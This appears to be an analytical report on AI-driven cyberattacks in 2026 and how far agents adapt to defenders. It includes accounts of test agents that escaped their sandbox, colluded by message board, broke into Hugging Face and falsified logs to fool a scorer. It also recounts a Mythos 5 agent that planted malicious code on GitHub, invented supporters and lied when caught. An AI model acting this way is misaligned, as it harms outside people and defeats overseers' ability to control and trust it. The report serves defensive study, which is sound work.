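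One program, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Google's Gemini model every hour to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that Google considered it experimental, with some features unfinished, and that it could not yet break into a network or device. Because the requests were hourly, the program's disguise changed, as the Stration worm's did, whether or not defenders had detected the previous one.

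Attackers used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, against targets in Ukraine. iTnews reports that Google attributed the program to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, and that the program queried Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model. PROMPTSTEAL fits the description of the Russian malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team found that summer.

Malware of this kind is vulnerable because it needs a connection to a model. If the model runs on a company's service, the company can close the account, and every copy that relies on it loses its source of new code at once. Defenders had cut off many machines infected with Conficker in a similar way. A copy of PROMPTFLUX that lost access to Gemini could not have written a replacement model.

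A China-linked espionage group tried to have Gemini design a system that would carry out the early steps of an intrusion by itself. The group never got beyond trying to build it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

By September 2026, some attackers had become less dependent on any one AI provider. Cybersecurity Dive describes another China-linked group whose automated attack system used a tool that could work with several models, including Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. If one company banned the group, it could still use the others' models. SiliconANGLE reports that Google also suspected a third group of running open-weight models inside its victims' cloud systems, where AI companies could not monitor the requests. The victims could still shut down those machines if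 they found them.

These arrangements make an AI-run attack harder to contain, but people set them up before the attacks began. They would count as level 2 if an agent lost access to one model during an intrusion and switched to another to continue.

### Agents that repaired their own failures

The credential theft that Google reported on 8 September 2026 was faster and needed less supervision than the espionage campaign. Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident response business, traced it to an attacker who probably wanted money. After getting into an organisation's cloud systems, the attacker combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions into a team of agents. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses and collected thousands of their passwords and keys. Building the system and running the attack took less than six hours in total.

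The attacker wrote the instructions and the agents dealt with errors as they arose, which is level 1. The agents also switched between internet addresses without an operator. That would be level 2 if they switched because a defender had blocked the previous address, but routine switching would be no more than what Conficker did when it computed a new list of domain names each day. Neither SiliconANGLE nor CyberInsider reports why the agents switched or describes a defender blocking anything during those six hours.

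The attack also ran from the first victim's cloud systems, so its traffic appeared to come from a legitimate organisation. This may have delayed the other victims' response. Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". If he is right, many criminals will have little use for agents that can deal with a defender's response.

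Press accounts disagree about how autonomous Google thought attacks had become by then. SiliconANGLE reports that Google had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets. CyberInsider reports more narrowly that Google had not seen a system that both discovers and exploits zero-days without human help. In November, Google announced that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived, but the system behind that announcement attacks flaws that already have patches. If CyberInsider's account is right, the announcement is consistent with Google's earlier statement, and nothing may have changed in between.

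#### A failed login and a fix 31 seconds later

The best public record of an agent correcting itself in a real attack is *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), from the cloud security company Sysdig. It describes an attacker that broke into an internet-facing server, searched it for passwords and keys, and moved on to a company's production database. The attacker encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted databases and left a ransom note. Clark concludes from more than 600 separate pieces of code that a language model ran the whole operation.

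The agent created an administrator account for itself but could not log in, probably because it had mistakenly left the password blank. Twelve seconds after the failure, it was testing two explanations at once. After 31 seconds it sent a correction that dealt with the cause, and 11 seconds later it logged in. Another time, a command failed without an explanation, and the agent's next attempt removed the obstacle. When a server's reply showed that the owner had replaced a default key, the agent gave up that route.

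The operation shows a strong form of level 1, in which the agent diagnosed the failure before trying again. Clark calls this adapting "in real time". The agent was quick, and it tested several explanations, as an attacker needs to do when a defender may have caused a failure. But the agent caused the failed login itself, and the replaced key was a static defence. The account doesn't describe anyone at the victim's company resisting the agent, even while it was deleting databases.

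Some details suggest that the first server was a honeypot. Clark writes that the agent read text planted on the target and acted on it, and that it did so again in sessions weeks apart. If the server was a decoy, the agent was apparently fooled more than once, which is poor evidence that it took into account what defenders could see.

A note in the agent's code also claimed that it had backed up the victim's data before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The payment address is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it also belongs to a working wallet. Clark could not determine whether the model had made it up or a person had supplied it.

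#### Four days inside a government

Defenders had more time to respond to a longer operation. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that in July 2026 nearly autonomous agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and stole more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days.

This may be the same attack that the AI company Dream described on 12 August without naming the country. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* reports that a Chinese-speaking operator ran up to eight agents at once against an Asia-Pacific government. The agents assessed their attacks and improved the next ones.

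Improving on an earlier attempt is level 1. An agent with 85 accounts also had the means for level 2, because it would have had plenty left to use if defenders had started closing them. To show that it reached level 2, investigators would have to identify an account that the agent lost and what it did next.

### Looking for unlocked doors

CyberStrikeAI is an open-source security-testing tool that attackers have adopted because it automates most of an intrusion. In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used it to take over more than 600 firewall devices in 55 countries, according to Rafati's *CyberStrikeAI*. The devices had weak passwords and management pages that anyone on the internet could reach, so the attacker needed no zero-day.

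In October 2026, CyberStrikeAI appeared in attacks on Japan. TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, found three servers that attackers had left exposed, containing target lists, logs and command histories. The Hacker News describes the findings in *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). On one server, CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, with tasks ranging from surveying targets and checking for flaws to stealing data and writing reports. The attacks targeted at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan.

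TrendAI found that the agents had carried out "validation activity" against these organisations, which means checking whether suspected weaknesses were real, so the number of organisations is not a count of break-ins. The system had produced a report on each organisation in the same format, with an index of evidence. These reports are good evidence that the process was automated, but they don't show how many of the organisations the attackers got into or whether any of them resisted.

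The other two servers show how widely attackers' use of AI varies. On one, a person led a 24-day campaign and used a language model to plan and write tools faster. On the other, an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns since January used AI only to develop tools and scripts. The Hacker News reports that nothing connects the three operators and that the models they used are unknown.

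TrendAI concluded that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", although attackers can now try thousands of them at once. Attackers with so many targets have little need to adapt, and when one organisation's defences hold, trying the next may even be the most profitable response. In an example with invented figures, an agent can use an hour either to replan for a 10% chance of getting past one defender or to check 200 organisations, 1% of which are unprotected. On average, replanning would yield 0.1 break-ins and moving on would yield two. An agent that gives up easily may therefore be following a sensible strategy rather than lacking ability.

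An attacker who wants one particular victim cannot move on like this. Two campaigns in Latin America chose their victims more deliberately. Trend Micro's *バイブハッキング* ("vibe hacking") describes two groups whose agents carried out every stage from the first break-in to the theft of data. The targets included government bodies in Mexico and financial organisations in Brazil. An Eventus Security advisory on the same campaigns adds that using agents did not guarantee success and that strong security settings could still stop an intrusion from going further. Such settings are static defences, so these campaigns are evidence only that agents can fail against good preparation.

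### Why the evidence is hard to read

#### Who writes the reports

Most of these reports come from companies with something to sell. Clark recommends software that detects threats as they happen, which Sysdig sells. Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. Hutchins's point that security vendors gain from alarm also applies to companies that sell models, since a frightening report can make a model look powerful.

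Findings that go against these interests deserve more weight. Anthropic had little commercial reason to publicise Claude's fabrications, which make the model look unreliable and the campaign less formidable. TrendAI's remark about unlocked doors likewise makes the attackers seem less advanced than their use of 44 agents suggests.

Security companies also disagree about how much a case matters. Clark presents JADEPUFFER as the first documented ransomware attack run by an agent. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) puts "first" in quotation marks and takes a calmer view of the attack. Neither assessment depends on how the agent would have coped with a defender.

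#### What each investigator can see

Each investigator saw only part of what it would take to establish that an agent had adapted:

| Investigator | What the investigator could observe | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The attackers' use of Claude | Their use of other companies' models |
| Sysdig | The code that the agent ran | The agent's instructions and settings |
| TrendAI | The attackers' tools, logs and results | Which AI models they used |

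A log can record that an agent stopped using one account and started using another a few seconds later, but it cannot show why. The agent may have recognised that a defender closed the first account, planned the switch in advance, or been working through a list. Even a switch immediately after a defender's action would be ambiguous if the agent changed accounts often. An agent that switches every ten minutes will, by chance, switch within one minute after a defender's action about 10% of the time.

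AI agents may be easier to study than human intruders in this respect, because they often write down their reasons. The code in the JADEPUFFER attack contained notes on why the agent had chosen each target. Defenders could search such notes for signs that an agent had noticed them. But the same notes contained the unsupported claim about a backup, so defenders would need to check an agent's explanation against what happened on the network.

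#### Which attacks come to light

Investigators may also miss the attackers who adapt best. TrendAI could study the three operators because they had left their servers open to the internet, a mistake more careful attackers would not make. Similarly, an agent that goes quiet when staff discuss an alarm is less likely to appear in a report.

Published cases could greatly understate how often AI-run attacks adapt to defenders. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 attacks adapt, and that investigators discover a tenth of those 20 and half of the other 80. They would find 42 attacks, two of which adapted, so adaptation would appear in about 5% of known cases when its true share was 20%. The published cases cannot rule out hidden adaptive attacks, but a lack of reports is not evidence that they exist.

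The published cases are also biased in the other direction, because companies are more likely to write about an attack in which AI did something striking than about one in which an agent achieved little. The cases may therefore make agents look more capable in general than they are, while underrepresenting agents that adapt to defenders.

A company with the full record of an agent's session could compare it, minute by minute, with the victim's record of its response. This would show more about adaptation than another count of victims. Investigators came closer to having such a comparison in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

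## Test agents that attacked real organisations

In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Agents being tested at Britain's AI Security Institute tried to get malicious code into a public software project. In both cases, investigators had the agents' records, including much of their written reasoning, and could compare them with what the defenders did.

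### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied software to the test machines. They also left each other messages on that server, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

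METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most hoped to find out how ExploitGym was scored. They thought the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

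The main events, with times in UTC, come from METR and from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity. They decide that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the internal server. OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, revokes their passwords and rebuilds it. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its tests. Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
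| 10 July | An agent finds working keys to Hugging Face accounts exposed online and shares them. |
| 11 July | Agents extract secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and run their own commands on one at 16:07. |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at about 01:30. Others spread through Hugging Face's internal systems. |
| 13 July | Agents copy private source code. Hugging Face locks them out. |
| 19–20 July | Agents take over part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI stops the tests and connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack. |

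Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on Thursday 16 July 2026, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. It uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the attack. The company closed the flaws, revoked the stolen passwords and keys, and rebuilt the affected machines.

The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They had been running commands on Hugging Face's servers for about 46 hours, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

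The order of events makes it unlikely that OpenAI staged the attack on Hugging Face to advertise its models, though the legal news service Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether AI companies had staged such incidents for that reason. Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen keys and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

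### How the agents reacted to the lockout

The lockout of 13 July is the clearest test of level 2 on the four-level scale, where an attacker continues by another route after containment. METR describes how three of the remaining agents reacted:

- One found that an access key for another service no longer worked, considered making a new one, and decided to wait.
- One got an error message, put it down to maintenance or heavy traffic, and decided to wait until the service recovered.
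- One recognised that its key was invalid and told the other agents that this line of work was dead.

None of the three agents mentions a defender in the reasoning METR reports. The second agent mistook a defender's action for an ordinary fault. METR's account of that day describes no attempt to find another way into Hugging Face, so on the public evidence the agents stopped and did not reach level 2.

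OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to events up to 13 July, so METR could not investigate whether any agents tried to return to Hugging Face later that week. OpenAI told METR that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the 13th. Its agents spent the following days attacking OpenAI's own systems. Being locked out of Hugging Face probably did not cause this change of target, because the agents had already retaken control of OpenAI's internal server by 08:46 on the 13th, more than five hours before the last recorded action at Hugging Face.

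METR's investigators also had too much material to read themselves, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts.

#### Losing the coordinators

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a day before the lockout, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but does not know what it was.

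Activity fell sharply, but the attack continued. Late that evening agents connected to Hugging Face's private network, and shortly after midnight they copied its source code. By 13 July a different agent was coordinating much of the remaining work. Nothing suggests that a defender removed the earlier coordinators, but doing so would not have ended the attack. This resilience would help a group of agents at level 2.

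#### Working out why things failed

The agents' test machines sometimes crashed and restarted without explanation. The agents' attempts to find out why are the best evidence of how they diagnose a change they did not cause. They first blamed a shortage of memory, but dropped the idea when other agents reported restarts without a shortage. Some predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and were wrong. Eventually one agent built an automatic log of restart times, which METR thinks revealed a minor detail of how the restarts worked.

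Hundreds of agents that share observations can rule out a wrong explanation faster than a single intruder, but the group worked on this problem from 9 to 12 July and never found the cause. That pace would be far too slow against a defender who was closing accounts.

### A repaired server and a new flaw

The agents' response to OpenAI's repair of its own server is the nearest thing to level 4, where an attacker replans after a patch blocks its way in. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, without the weakness that had let agents take control of it. Later that day, three attempts to reach the internet through it failed. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had found a way to the internet again.

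They took longer to regain full control of the server. Attempts to obtain administrator rights failed after 9 July, but on the 13th agents succeeded by exploiting another previously unknown flaw.

These agents clearly had the skill that level 4 requires, which is finding a new flaw in a patched system. But OpenAI had paused its cybersecurity tests during the repair, and the agents that METR studied started after the repair. They had never used the old route, so they had no earlier plan to revise. The patched server was a static defence for them, and trying one approach after another until something worked was an impressive form of level 1.

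OpenAI says it trained the model while agents were using the old server to exchange messages and reach the internet. New agents may therefore have started out after the patch with a tendency to look for such routes, even though OpenAI had wiped the earlier messages. It made little difference to the defenders whether the same agents returned or new ones arrived, because the patch kept agents off the internet for less than two days.

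### Hiding from a scorer

The agents put a lot of effort into concealing their actions from a scorer they imagined. At least 96 of the transcripts contain false records of what an agent's commands had done. In the cases METR saw, every agent that gave a reason for tampering with its records wanted to fool the automated scorer, never a human investigator. This concealment does not meet level 3, which requires an attacker to respond to what defenders are doing at the time.

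By 12 July the agents held several kinds of access key for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. They could have used these keys to read the security team's discussions of the intrusion, as Scattered Spider would have done. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that the agents did this.

There is also no report that agents noticed OpenAI's response on 19 July. An alert came at 12:03, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. Agents kept gaining access to more of OpenAI's research systems during those five and a half hours. OpenAI then ended the runs, so the agents had no chance to react.

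### The AI Security Institute's incident

A week later, an agent did respond to people who challenged it. The AI Security Institute was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, disclosed on 4 August 2026, in ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

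Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. Later agents also found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

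The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits, though agents sometimes behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed.

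#### A cover story for the reviewers

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 hid malicious code in a change it proposed to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented people to vouch for the change. Another GitHub user recognised the code as malicious and said so publicly.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent denied any wrongdoing, then replaced the malicious code with a different version while claiming to have corrected an accident. It also used a second identity to present this explanation as independently verified, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. The institute says the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human maintainer of the project refused the code.

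This is level 3, and the clearest published example of an AI agent adapting to a defender outside a purpose-built test. The people who examined the code were not a security team, but they acted against the attack while it was under way, and the agent changed its behaviour in response to what they had seen. An intruder who merely switches accounts may have planned the switch in advance, but this agent could not have planned its answer to the accusation before anyone made one.

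The problem was also easy to diagnose, because the other user publicly told the agent what was wrong. The agent responded with a cover story, so the case does not show that an agent inside a network would reduce its activity at the right time to avoid detection.

The agent's reasoning included doubts about whether its surroundings were real, and the institute cannot yet say how far it believed it was in a fictional test. This matters a great deal for judging how the model would treat people it knew to be real, but less for judging adaptation, since the agent changed its behaviour in response to the objections whatever it believed.

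#### How staff ended it

On the morning of 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. They stopped every run and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, and the institute had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran.

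The institute does not describe any reaction by the agents to this shutdown. It also found no attempt to attack its own systems.

### Removed safeguards and unusual budgets

One objection is that both incidents happened under conditions no ordinary user would meet. OpenAI later tested how often a model attacks outside systems during ExploitGym. It reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. If that reduction had applied evenly in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. Possibly none would have, because the agents drew one another into it.

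This is a good argument about how often agents will attack someone unasked, but a weaker one about what they can do when somebody wants them to attack. OpenAI (2026) and the AI Security Institute had removed safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and a criminal would try to remove them too. No company can stop a criminal from doing this to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is as capable as Mythos 5.

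The unusual amount of computing is harder to dismiss, because more computing makes an agent more capable. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, let some of them reason far more than its products allow, and found that those agents were more likely to join the message board. It has not published how much computing they used, so any estimate of the cost is rough. On the institute's ranges, 100 million tokens cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. If each of the 700 attacking agents used that many, the attack would have cost about $60,000, which is too much for a casual criminal but easily affordable for a government or a successful ransomware gang.

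The test conditions may also have hidden some ability to adapt. OpenAI had told its agents to exploit one named flaw and nothing else. They went to Hugging Face for clues about a scorer, and had largely failed to find any by the time they were locked out. The agents that waited for their keys to work again had little reason to try to regain access, whereas an attacker would tell its agents to expect defenders and to keep their access.

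## Patching and containment: which side responds first

Attackers who use AI can now exploit some flaws within days of their disclosure, before many organisations have installed the fix. Once an intruder is inside a network, defenders can sometimes cut off the intruder's access within an hour of an alert, but the alert may take days to come.

### A patch is also a clue

Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the software before and after the update. But for defenders, as Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, says of a patch in an Information Age article, *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), "it only protects you once you've installed it".

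Conficker appeared four weeks after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used, and still spread to many computers that lacked the update. Attackers now move sooner. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025.

A case from August 2026 shows how little time defenders can have after a flaw is disclosed. Attackers had already been exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, as zero-days. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits, Riley reports. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that apparently also used language models to build its exploits hit hundreds of organisations. In one victim's network, the attackers went from an initial foothold to administrative control within minutes.

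How much a faster exploit helps an attacker depends on how quickly defenders patch. Suppose, as an invented example, that the number of unpatched computers halves every week, or every day if defenders hurry:

| Time until attackers have a working exploit | Still unpatched if the number halves weekly | Still unpatched if the number halves daily |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 6% | Almost none |
| 4 days | 67% | 6% |
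| 1 day | 91% | 50% |

Attackers facing slow defenders gain most by cutting the time they take to write an exploit from weeks to days. Cutting it further, from four days to one, adds much less against these defenders but makes an eightfold difference against fast ones. Organisations that patch quickly therefore have the most to lose if attackers learn to write exploits even faster.

### What exploit_agent did

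A system that Google calls exploit_agent automates the attacker's side of this race. It uses several language models to infer what each update to a popular web application repairs, then writes an exploit and runs it. Google found it on a server that the system's operator had left exposed, and based its announcement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" on it.

The server also held stolen data that pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state. According to Matthews, Google also did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into, so the operation's scale is unclear.

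Google's analysts believe no human was in the loop at any stage of the attack, but a person did set the system up, since Otto mentions a configuration file with instructions on where its user should enter access keys. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, described what was new more narrowly, telling Information Age that the attackers had used language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in.

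That description stops at the point where a defender inside the victim's network could start to affect the attack. Google also found scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and keeping access, including one that removed rival attackers' tools. Neither Otto nor Information Age reports whether AI agents chose when to run these scripts, or how the system behaved if a victim tried to remove it.

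#### Why this is not level 4

A vendor's patch triggers exploit_agent, so the system resembles level 4 on the four-level scale. But the vendor is not the victim, and the system can break into only those computers whose owners have not yet acted on the patch.

The patch also makes the system's work easier, since the changed code shows where the flaw is. At level 4 the patch makes the work harder, because it closes a route the attacker was using and gives no hint of another. Inferring a flaw from its repair is a valuable skill, but it is easier than finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out.

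The comparison with level 4 works better for the whole campaign than for a single victim. As vendors fix old flaws, their patches reveal new ones that the system can exploit, so it always has somebody to attack. A victim who installs updates promptly may never face it again. Conficker's creators, by contrast, had to overcome measures aimed specifically at their worm.

Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to point language models at patched flaws than to search for zero-days, because each patch gives the models a limited amount of code to examine. If so, many attackers will have little reason to develop level 4, even if their models could manage it.

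Tools like exploit_agent also trade stealth for speed, but their noisy traces help a victim only if somebody looks at them in time.

### More flaws exploited before a fix exists

Some attackers exploit vulnerabilities before a patch is available. According to Otto, Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

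August's figure is unlikely to be due to chance. If exploited zero-days came to light independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about 0.2% of the time. But they are not fully independent, because a single campaign can use several. The two PaperCut flaws, which attackers used together, would count as two.

The increase doesn't show how many of these flaws AI helped to find or exploit. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google discovered it first and may have prevented the attack.

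Faster patching does not protect against flaws that have no patch. If the August figure is typical, defenders will rely more on containment, and attackers will encounter it more often.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that had been in the software for more than a decade. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had found related bugs in 2024, but nobody then knew how to exploit them. In 2026 a security team at the company Calif built working exploits with some help from AI. This fits Epoch AI's finding that recent models have improved most clearly at developing exploits.

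Attackers began trying to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). PHP released its patches four days later, on 21 October.

Some defenders were early too. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) gives a timeline from the company's own security network. At 10:13 UTC on the 21st, CrowdSec had a filter in place to block attempts to use the flaws, and at 10:37 it blocked one. The official records of the flaws appeared at 13:34, and PHP's fix followed at 14:00. Although a filter like this is a static defence once it is running, people responded quickly by distributing it that morning.

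#### Hundreds of exploits, few of which worked

Hundreds of purported exploits were circulating within days of the patch. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.

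Four days later there was still no widespread exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses. Attackers had succeeded 35 times against decoy servers run by the researcher Adel Karimi, who had set them up to favour the attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency because it could not confirm how the intruders had got in.

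Confirmed break-ins soon followed, but there were only a few. By 29 October, the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026).

In the most serious known case, a suspected China-linked attacker took full control of 25 servers and broke into a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the exploit as AI-assisted. Greig reports that the attacker had tailored the exploit to one vendor's firewall and, when it did not give full control, combined it with a flaw in Linux. Getting past that limit was level 1 because nobody had put the limit there in response to the attack.

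#### Why the damage was limited

Whittaker concluded on 30 October that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking on 3 December whether the security industry had overreacted.

The damage may have been limited because the flaws were hard to exploit. CrowdSec found that no public exploit worked reliably on a default installation as of 26 October. But the security company Trail of Bits had built, and kept private, an exploit that its chief executive called "production-grade". If he was right, skilled people could build a reliable exploit even though hundreds of public attempts had failed.

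The other explanation is that defenders patched, filtered or disconnected their servers in time. The two explanations are hard to separate, because defenders had the same week to install the update that attackers had to improve their exploits. In the PaperCut case, researchers had working exploits within a day, and attackers hit hundreds of organisations. AI seems to have shortened the time defenders have to respond most where the exploit was easy to write, and otherwise to have produced a lot of noise.

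The aftermath also gives a rough idea of what level 4 would require. On 23 November, 33 days after the October patches, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another PHP flaw had reopened the route those patches closed. An agent adapting during an attack would have to make a similar discovery before the defender removed it from the network, which might leave it hours or less.

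### How long defenders take to respond

Published times from the tests and incidents of 2026 show where defenders lose time, although they are too few and too unusual to be typical:

| Case | From first hostile activity to alert | From alert to containment |
|---|---|---|
| AI defender on a simulated health provider's network | 32 minutes | 16 minutes |
| AI Security Institute, stopping its own agents | About 3 days | Less than 1 hour |
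| OpenAI, stopping its own agents on 19 July | – | More than 5½ hours |
| Hugging Face, from the agents' first commands on its servers to their last | About 46 hours in total | (included) |

At the AI Security Institute, almost all the delay came before the alert. If staff had taken one minute instead of an hour to stop the agents, the incident would have been less than 2% shorter.

OpenAI's delay came after the alert. Its staff had also investigated an alert about the agents on 27 June and decided that the test didn't need to stop. So even after an alert, the search for an intruder continues until somebody understands how serious the alert is.

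Whether these times are short enough depends on the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to complete the Zero Energy range. A defender who noticed the attack halfway through and took an hour to respond would have more than six hours to spare. In the PaperCut campaign, attackers gained control of one network within minutes, which left almost no time for a person to read an alert. Vanderlee told Information Age that agents now try several routes, fix errors and "achieve objectives in seconds and minutes".

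Only automatic containment could interrupt an attack that fast, and, as Marcus Hutchins argues, ordinary software can provide it.

Faster containment would also make adaptation more important. An agent that finishes in ten minutes doesn't need to adapt to a defender who takes an hour, but if the defender's software reacts in ten seconds, the agent has to find another route or fail. Faster containment would therefore stop many simple attacks and show which agents can reach level 2.

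### Recognising an agent sooner

In a report on detecting offensive cyber agents, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed four measures: identifiers for AI agents, honeypots for agents, automated triage of alerts, and a shared standard for alerts. The events of 2026 give some indication of how well each might work.

#### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a label that lets the operator of a website or network recognise an AI agent and, depending on the design, trace who is responsible for it. Identifiers would be most useful when an agent causes harm that its owner did not intend. Hugging Face did not know whose model was attacking it in July, and OpenAI learned of its role only days later. With an identifier on the agents' traffic, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI during the attack.

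Criminals have no reason to label their agents, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the label off. Labels could still help a little. If most legitimate agents carried them, defenders could treat unlabelled automated traffic with more suspicion.

#### Honeypots for agents

Honeypots give unusually clear warnings, since employees have little reason to touch a system that does no real work. So far, AI agents have been easy to catch this way. They repeatedly touched honeypots in the AgentCyberRange tests, and the agent in the JADEPUFFER attack acted on text that somebody had planted on the server.

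Decoys will lose some of their value if agents learn to recognise them. But an agent that avoided anything suspicious would also pass up some real opportunities, so a good decoy could slow an attacker without catching it.

#### Automated alert triage

Triage means sorting alerts by urgency. In the test on a simulated health provider's network, the monitoring system raised 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. A person spending one minute on each would need 69 hours to read them all.

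Language models can do this triage, but it saves little time if the people who must act on the results are away. Hugging Face was already using models for triage when the July attack began, yet the agents ran commands on its servers for nearly two days, mostly over a weekend.

#### A shared alert standard

If organisations used the same format for alerts, one organisation's software could read another's alerts without anyone translating them. This would help most against attackers who try the same method on thousands of targets, since an alert from the first victim could protect the rest.

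In one example of what sharing can achieve, 1,730 sensors in CrowdSec's network, run by 771 organisations in 73 countries, blocked attempts to exploit the PHP flaws over five days. The network had blocked 17 internet addresses before the flaws had official records. These are the company's own figures, and they cover blocked requests, so they don't measure how many break-ins the network prevented.

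When organisations share information, a description of the attack itself would stay useful for longer than a list of the addresses it came from. From Friday to Sunday, about 130 new addresses a day appeared in the attempts on the PHP flaws, and none of them would have been on a list compiled the day before. The agents in September's credential theft also switched addresses without an operator.

### Repairs written by AI

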